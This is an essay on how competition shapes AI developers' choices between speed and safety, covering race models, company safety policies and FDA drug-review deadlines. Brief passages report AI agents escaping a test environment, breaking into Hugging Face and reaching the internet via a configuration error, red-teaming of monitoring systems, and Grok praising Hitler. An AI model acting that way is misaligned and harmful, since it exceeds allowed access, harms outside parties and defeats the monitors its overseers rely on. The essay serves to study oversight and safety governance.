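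Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's abilities, limits and dangers. Barak called the company's conduct "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism. He acknowledged working for a competitor, but anyone could check that the card was missing.

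Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, defended the company by saying it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). He gave no results, and xAI did not answer questions about whether a card existed.

If Hendrycks was right, xAI had already done the slow part. Publishing the results need not have delayed the release, because Google and OpenAI had both released models first and published their cards later, though this also drew criticism. Competition does not explain the silence either, since most large rivals were publishing at least some safety information about their most powerful models. xAI had also promised to be open about its risk assessments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, so the company probably saw some danger. The remaining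 explanations include disorganisation, dislike of disclosure and embarrassing results, and nobody outside xAI could tell which was right.

xAI did later publish a risk management framework and its first model card. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from AI Lab Watch, criticises them for doing very little to reduce risk. For misalignment, the framework accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. AI Lab Watch objects that this test has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. If the critic is right, xAI behaved like a developer seeking approval, since it produced the documents after people complained that they were missing. But the company may also have planned to publish them all along.

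### What OpenAI monitors during training

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models changed a great deal in 2026. METR and Redwood Research tested the July version of the system that watched the company's internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began. Monitoring also fell short during an evaluation in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards had been "intentionally not enabled" for that test, and that the company's own report showed its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing.

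OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* states that by October the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In November, the company said its monitors tracked all activity by its frontier research models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the monitors also covered most other uses, including all internal use of models with tools.

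OpenAI reported that the safety monitoring system it introduced in August added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. With a fixed number of processors, a 20 percent overhead means that a developer can do about 17 percent less of the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2). A developer can keep its speed by buying more processors.

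OpenAI also reported delays, though it did not attribute a specific number of days to monitoring. In August, it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses, so much of that time went to security. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to reach the internet. EconoTimes reports that the company postponed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not yet met its own safety standards for them. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases, but says it gains confidence in return.

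### Is regulation to blame for Europe's lag?

Europe has few large technology companies, and opponents of regulation often blame its strict digital laws. If they are right, a government that wants a strong AI industry has to give up some protection for its citizens.

Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri relies on, rejects this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) and blames four other obstacles. Europe's market is fragmented, so a start-up that expands from Portugal to Poland has to deal with another language and different national laws, while one in Texas can sell to the whole United States much more easily. Europe's capital markets are shallow, so many firms depend on bank loans, and banks prefer borrowers with buildings or machines to offer as security, which software start-ups rarely have. Bankruptcy law in many member states is hard on founders who fail, which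 discourages risky ventures. The United States has also been better at attracting skilled migrants, who founded many of its technology companies.

The dates give Bradford some support. Google began in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, whereas the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018 and its AI Act became law in 2024. These laws can't have caused a gap that opened years before they existed. However, Europe had a data protection directive from 1995, so it already regulated data before the GDPR.

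Other researchers have found that the rules do have drawbacks. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel concluded that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the Google Play store. The number of new apps fell by half in the months after it took effect. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

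These findings are compatible with Bradford's. A law can drive out many small apps without being the reason Europe has no Google. Draghi's report also blames fragmented markets and a shortage of risk capital, so it differs from Bradford mainly over how much weight to give regulation. The shortage of capital also makes regulation harder to bear. A well-funded company can pay lawyers to deal with a new rule that may put a start-up out of business if it can't raise money. Deeper capital markets would therefore reduce the burden of regulation even if the law stayed the same.

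The GDPR protects privacy, so the number of apps it removed is weak evidence of how burdensome a rule on testing dangerous models would be. But Bradford's argument shows that a government could abolish its AI safety rules and leave in place most of the obstacles that held its industry back.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The rules would instead apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late, and companies needed them to comply. A company can't easily follow a rule when nobody has settled how to measure compliance, and more staff for the bodies that write the standards might have avoided some of the delay. The proposal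 also reflected a wider campaign to cut costs for business.

### Capability gains presented as safety gains

Developers may exaggerate the conflict between speed and safety, but they can also hide it by presenting ordinary improvements in their models as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues, named this practice.

Ren and colleagues collected the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. From these they calculated one capability score for each model, a weighted sum whose weights capture as much as possible of the difference between models. They then measured how closely the models' results on a safety test followed that score:

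$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(\text{capability score},\ \text{safety test score})$$

If ρ is close to 1, the most capable models also do best on the safety test. A developer could then improve its safety result by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

More capable models scored better on many safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They scored worse on tests of dangerous knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, because they have more of this knowledge too. A developer that reported only the first group of tests could therefore show steady progress on safety while its models became more useful to criminals.

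A safety improvement can be real even if it correlates highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is less likely to mislead its users, and training models to follow instructions made them both more useful and less prone to accidents. The problem arises when a company counts such gains as evidence that it is investing enough in safety. Customers would have paid for them anyway, and they provide no information about the harms that get worse as models improve. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability does not solve by itself.

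Later work tried to build tests that meet this standard. The MASK test, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, separates honesty from accuracy. It records a model's answer under neutral conditions, then pressures the model to say something else, and counts a lie when the two answers conflict. A model can therefore pass while being mistaken, or fail despite knowing the correct answer. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a developer can't improve its honesty score just by building a bigger model.

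xAI adopted this test, but its rule would have allowed the release of a model that lied in 49 percent of cases. Even a test that resists safetywashing protects nobody if the developer sets the passing mark that low or if, as AI Lab Watch argues, the test measures the wrong danger.

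## What does competition do to the choice between speed and safety?

Competition may push a developer to rush a release even if it and all its rivals would prefer to go slowly. Researchers study this with race models, simplified games in which each player decides how careful to be and being first brings a large reward. The models can't predict what a particular company will do, but researchers can use them to find which assumptions lead to recklessness. Results from different models conflict even on the basic question of whether a third or fourth competitor makes a race more dangerous.

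### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which much of the later work builds on, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

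A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all n teams start with the same safety. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

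$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, which means that luck in capability can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

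| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer and, in these examples, more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowing more about each other's capabilities also makes it more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 results in a safety level of 0.3, and so a 70 percent chance of disaster.

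Neither result always holds. Extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. As for knowledge, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

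### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and accept that AGI could end in catastrophe, according to an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

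If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Firms expect to gain from AGI as long as their number stays below a critical level. Beyond that level, they race even though AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

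A small model shows how this can happen. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Each of n firms puts a share x of its effort into speed and the rest into safety, and its chance of winning is proportional to its x. If a firm wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability kx, where k measures how dangerous speed is. A win without a disaster is worth V to the winner, and every firm loses L if a disaster happens.

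Start with all firms choosing the same x, and let one of them consider adding a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε(n−1)/(n²x). Winning instead of a rival is worth (1−kx)V, because the danger of disaster is practically the same whoever wins.
2. It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. In that case its extra speed adds kε to the risk of disaster, which would cost it both the prize V and the loss L.
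3. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2x}(1-kx)V = \frac{k}{n}(V+L)$$

4. Multiplying both sides by n²x gives

$$(n-1)(1-kx)V = n\,kx\,(V+L)$$

5. Solving for the risk of disaster, kx, gives

$$kx = \frac{(n-1)V}{(n-1)V + n(V+L)}$$

With two firms and V = L = 1, the risk is 1/(1+4), or 20 percent. Each firm has a 40 percent chance of a safe win and a 20 percent chance of suffering a disaster, so it expects to gain 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If both put almost no effort into speed, each would expect to gain nearly 0.5. Both firms would prefer that outcome, but neither can reach it alone, because a firm that slows down while its rival doesn't will probably lose.

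| Firms | Risk of disaster | Expected gain of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With four firms, everyone would be better off if nobody built the technology. But each firm stays in, because if it withdrew, it would still face a 27 percent risk from the other three and have no chance of the prize, so it would expect to lose 0.27 instead of 0.09.

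This might explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that these companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up. The model doesn't prove that this is their motive, because a company that doubted the danger but wanted publicity, or rules that burden smaller rivals, might behave the same way.

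Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from committing itself to caution. The invented model illustrates this, again with two firms, V = L = 1, and k = 1. Each firm starts with 20 percent of its effort on speed. Suppose one firm cuts this to 10 percent and its rival believes it will stay there. The rival's best response is to cut its own share to about 15.5 percent, because it no longer needs as much speed to win. The risk of disaster falls from 20 to 13 percent. The cautious firm's expected gain rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, while its rival's nearly doubles, to 0.38.

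In the invented model, a worse catastrophe makes firms more careful. Raising L from 1 to 9 lowers the two-firm risk from 20 to about 5 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that a larger catastrophe widens the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it.

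The difference probably depends on whether a firm believes it can affect the risk. If the catastrophe will happen no matter which firm comes first, a firm can ignore it when deciding whether to lead or follow. In the invented model, a firm can't ignore it because its own restraint lowers the risk. Warnings about catastrophe may therefore slow down only developers who think their caution matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment, presumably because the firm that caused the damage would bear a cost its rivals would not.

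### When extra competitors reduce the danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year before Polborn's paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, presents a model that suggests the opposite. It begins with the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists on both sides of the war worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, said he would stop if the chance turned out to be more than about three in a million. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right theory.

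In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but if any player loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends on the least careful player. A player with tighter restrictions than the others gives up strength without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level. The player who most wants to win determines how loose that level can be.

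Provided that no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe, two players are then the worst case, and adding more reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. The table compares Polborn's formula with the invented model, using the same prize and loss (V = L = 1) and the same rule for winning.

| Firms | Risk if only the winner can cause disaster | Risk if the least careful firm sets it |
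|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 5 | 29% | 12% |
| 10 | 31% | 8% |

In both models, a firm in a crowded field gains less from a little extra speed, because it still has many others to beat. The invented model assumes, as Armstrong and colleagues did, that only the winner can cause a disaster. A reckless firm that loses the race does no harm, and with ten firms it loses nine times out of ten, so its recklessness adds less risk as the field grows. In Polborn's model, however, a firm that goes further than the others raises the risk whether it wins or loses, so it faces nearly all of that added risk however many competitors it has.

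For AI, it seems wrong to assume that losers are harmless. The intrusions of 2026 involved agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which can't all have been winning the race. But Polborn's assumption of a single threshold may understate the risk when there are many developers. It fits accidents, which each company can have separately, less well than it fits a hidden fact of nature, such as whether the atmosphere can burn. If ten developers each run a separate 2 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

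Polborn's other main result is that when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, even players with little interest in the prize take large risks. Suppose two players each value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. If a player with 5 percent looser restrictions is 16 percent more likely to win than its rival, the risk of catastrophe is about 7 percent. If the same 5 percent makes it more than four times as likely to win, the risk is 42 percent.

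### Who gets the benefit of better safety methods?

So far the danger of speed, k, has stayed fixed. A better safety method lowers it, and one would expect the risk of disaster to fall as well. However, k appears in the equilibrium formula only as part of kx. The formula fixes the product, so when k halves, x doubles. With two firms and V = L = 1:

| Danger of speed (k) | Share of effort on speed (x) | Risk of disaster (kx) |
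|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 5% |

By the third row, researchers have made speed five times less dangerous, but the firms have used all of the improvement to go faster, and neither firm has gained on the other. Below k = 0.2, the firms have no more effort to move into speed, so further improvements do reduce the risk.

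This is risk compensation, which Rasmussen noted in drivers with anti-lock brakes, made worse by competition. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, describes it using a model that Robert Trager and colleagues developed in 2022. The group imagines a breakthrough that lets developers make many AI systems safer at little cost, and asks why those systems might be just as risky a few years later. People who wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets usually offset only part of the added safety by taking more risks, but a company racing against rivals may offset all of it.

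Trager and colleagues' model also has a limit on speed, a "performance boundary" beyond which more performance is too expensive. From this, Modeling Cooperation draws the counterintuitive conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary and can't trade the gain in safety for more performance.

The invented model gives the same result. Suppose a new method cuts k from 0.3 to 0.15. Two firms that would lose only the prize in a disaster (L = 0) were already putting all their effort into speed, so their risk drops from 30 to 15 percent. Two firms that would also lose nine times the prize (L = 9) were holding back, and they now speed up until their risk is back to about 5 percent. The method makes only the careless firms safer, but this is no reason to prefer them, because the careful firms are still about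 three times safer.

Complete compensation also depends on convenient assumptions. If going faster cost the firms money as well as making them less safe, they would not double their speed when k halved, and risk would fall somewhat. On the other hand, Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety method might help researchers push the performance boundary outward, which would let careless firms speed up too. In one special case of the model, a safety improvement raises the total risk, but the group considers this highly unlikely in practice.

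These models apply to improvements such as Anthropic's cheaper classifiers for screening conversations. The company can use the savings to improve protection, lower prices or buy more computing power for its next AI model, and a company under heavy competitive pressure has a reason to choose the computing power.

### Does scarcer computing power help?

If competitors turn every saving into speed, making their resources more expensive might slow them down. Jensen and colleagues tested this idea with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety, its performance p and safety s are

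$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of spending produces results. The important parameter is θ, the model's safety tax, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

Suppose a developer doubles both kinds of spending. Performance grows by a factor of 2^β, which makes safety harder, so the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of

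$$2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

With α = β = 0.5, the factor is 1.19 if θ = 0.5 and 0.71 if θ = 2, so extra computing power makes the developer safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. For identical competitors, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise the developers cut back on safety as well as performance, and the higher price does harm.

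Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Measuring it would require repeating the safety-training experiments on a series of increasingly capable models, using a measure of safety that is comparable across all of them.

Subsidies can also increase the risk. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the race very safe, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. But a small subsidy can narrow the gap between two competitors or push one to compete harder, which makes the race more dangerous. Helping the more careful developer usually improves safety if it is much more careful than its rivals, but often reduces safety if the difference is slight. A government that gave only a small subsidy to the most responsible company might therefore increase the risk.

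Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can help or harm safety, but in their model the effect depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, but above the critical number of firms they make it less safe. In both models, limiting computing power does not reliably improve safety, but the conditions a government would need to check before trying it differ.

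### How big is the prize?

All of these results assume that coming first is worth a lot. If the prize in the invented model falls from 1 to 0.1 while the loss stays at 1, the two-firm risk drops from 20 to about 4 percent. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, took the danger of a race seriously but warned that the advantage of being first may be weak. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. Some studies of other industries have found that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first.

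Askell and colleagues also doubted that the AI race has an end point. Companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as they do in many technologies. They would still benefit from speed, especially when the gap between them is small, but no company would win everything by being a month early. A company with a comfortable lead has less reason to give up safety.

Supporters of a national race to AGI often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this, arguing that supporters overestimate what the winner would gain and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A country that races because it assumes its rival will race anyway may therefore help cause that rival to race.

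Another assumption of the models is that safety only slows a company down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which caution attracts talented staff and competitors copy it to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in that practice.

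If caution attracts enough good researchers, a firm that shifts effort from speed to safety may not reduce its chance of winning, which would change the equilibrium. The evidence is an account by one executive, Amodei, of his own company's influence, and a practice that takes little effort will spread more easily than one that delays a release by months. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

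### A race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online raced in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the opponent did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

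Players who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out their earnings, but only if they won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 percent risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, would predict their choices. But players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60 and 90 percent, and their attitude to risk made no significant difference. The researchers later added the 10 percent version to test whether a lower risk would produce a bigger contrast.

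The rules of the game help to explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 units each. A player who switches to Unsafe in just one round wins by half a step and can expect to earn more at every level of risk. Even with the 90 percent maximum, the switch adds a risk of only 10 percent and raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 units.

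Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Most clearly, among players who had just chosen Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis excluded the players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was the opposite. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them before anyone treats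 them as established.

A laboratory game can show how people react when they know the rules and the stakes, and it can separate reactions that are hard to tell apart in real life. This one suggests that people copy a rival's risky move even if they have no special taste for risk. It can't show that competition itself caused the unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a version in which people play alone for the same rewards. The game also left out what matters most in the race models, which is that an AI disaster would hit competitors and the public too. In the game, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. The participants were also individuals choosing between two buttons, whereas a company's board has months to deliberate and can consult lawyers and safety staff.

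### Rivals in company safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competitors in their safety policies, but in different ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

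The clause commits OpenAI to confirming that the risks have really changed before it makes any adjustment, and to acknowledging the adjustment publicly. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably compared with the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

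The condition about overall risk is the hardest to apply. If a careless rival has already released a dangerous system, releasing another may seem to add little risk, much as the firm in the invented model sees little point in withdrawing while three others keep racing. Every company can reason this way in turn. OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, although its promise to announce that judgement would at least let outsiders object.

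Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents its approach as a response to a collective action problem. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a rewritten policy, which argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Version 3.4, in effect since July, was still current on Anthropic's website in early December.

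An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
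| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises apply when Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals or when its rivals are careful. They don't cover a close race against a careless rival, where the models predict the most danger. The omission fits Anthropic's reasoning, since it thinks a lone pause could backfire in such a race. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

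The policy lets Anthropic be more careful than it has promised. The company clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models on its own initiative (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But rivals can rely less on a freedom to pause than on a promise, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down in response to a promise they believe.

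*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Participants in the experiment similarly became more likely to choose Unsafe once their opponent had done so.

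## What happened when drug review and vaccine development were made faster?

In the race models, a developer can go faster only by taking effort away from safety. Two American medical programmes tried to gain speed by spending more instead. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 paid for extra staff to review new drugs, but also set deadlines for the reviews. Operation Warp Speed, in 2020, paid companies to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines while still testing them. Here efficiency means taking less calendar time, and safety means protecting patients from harmful side effects.

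### Fees in return for deadlines

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence that it works and is reasonably safe. Between 1980 and 1992 the average review took about two and a half years, according to an article from the Cato Institute. Drug companies and AIDS activists pressed for faster decisions, but the FDA lacked the staff to make them.

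Under the 1992 act, companies paid a fee with each application, at first $100,000 for those with clinical data, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA had to act on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance over existing treatments. Congress cut the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives the results.

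| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Median time to approval, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median time to approval, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| FDA staff doing everything else | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |

Some of the drop in review times would have happened without the act. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) found in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that review times were already falling by about 2 percent a year before it passed. They estimate that the act sped up the decline by 6 to 7 percent a year at first, and by 3 to 4 percent a year after 1997.

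The last row of the table shows a drawback of faster drug review. To collect the fees, the FDA had to keep up its own spending on drug review, and for years Congress didn't fund its staff's pay rises. The agency made up the difference by cutting its other work, and it inspected fewer makers of medical devices. These cuts may have reduced protection for people who rely on pacemakers or food inspections, even as patients got new drugs sooner.

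The FDA could also meet a deadline without making a final decision, by sending the company a letter that listed the remaining problems. When the company answered, a new round of review began. The share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2001. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median time to approval rose from about 13 months to 20.

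### What the extra staff achieved

The 1992 act added staff and deadlines at the same time, so comparing the years before and after it can't separate their effects. But the number of reviewers also varied before 1992. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) used this variation to study 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of money for staff mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies.

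That estimate can't hold for every hundred people hired. GAO counted more than 1,000 additional reviewers, which would imply a saving of about 35 months, longer than a typical review took in 1993. Each new group of reviewers probably saved less time than the one before. The FDA had also promised companies more meetings, and its reviewers estimated that one comprehensive meeting required 125 to 545 staff hours.

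### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, then studied the effect of the deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, using new drugs the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports the findings they published in 2008. After the act, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review. Approvals had not clustered this way in the four decades before the act.

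Companies were later three times as likely to take the drugs in the cluster off the market and twice as likely to discontinue at least one dosage form. The drugs were also two to seven times as likely to receive a black-box warning, the most severe warning on an American drug label.

FDA officials disputed this. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites a reply by Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, and a 2017 paper by Schick and colleagues, as evidence against the robustness of the original results. Robustness is a serious worry because withdrawals are so rare. GAO found only nine among the new drugs the FDA approved from 1993 to 2000, so moving two or three drugs from one group to the other could greatly change the ratio.

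Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first studied the timing of 1,034 approvals, adjusting for the number of staff. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and by the eighth month its chances had fallen to a twelfth of the peak. For standard drugs, the chance of approval peaked in the twelfth month. That peak moved to the tenth month when Congress shortened the deadline, a shift that hiring can't explain.

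The study then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The standard errors imply wide ranges, roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the study is much better evidence that a difference exists than of its size.

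The pattern might be due to difficult drugs rather than rushed reviews. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so its review is more likely to be unfinished as the deadline approaches, and the drug may also turn out to be more dangerous. In 2008, Carpenter's team found no sign that the drugs in the cluster were riskier to begin with. For example, they were no more likely to be the first of their kind. But reviewers know things about an application that don't appear in a dataset.

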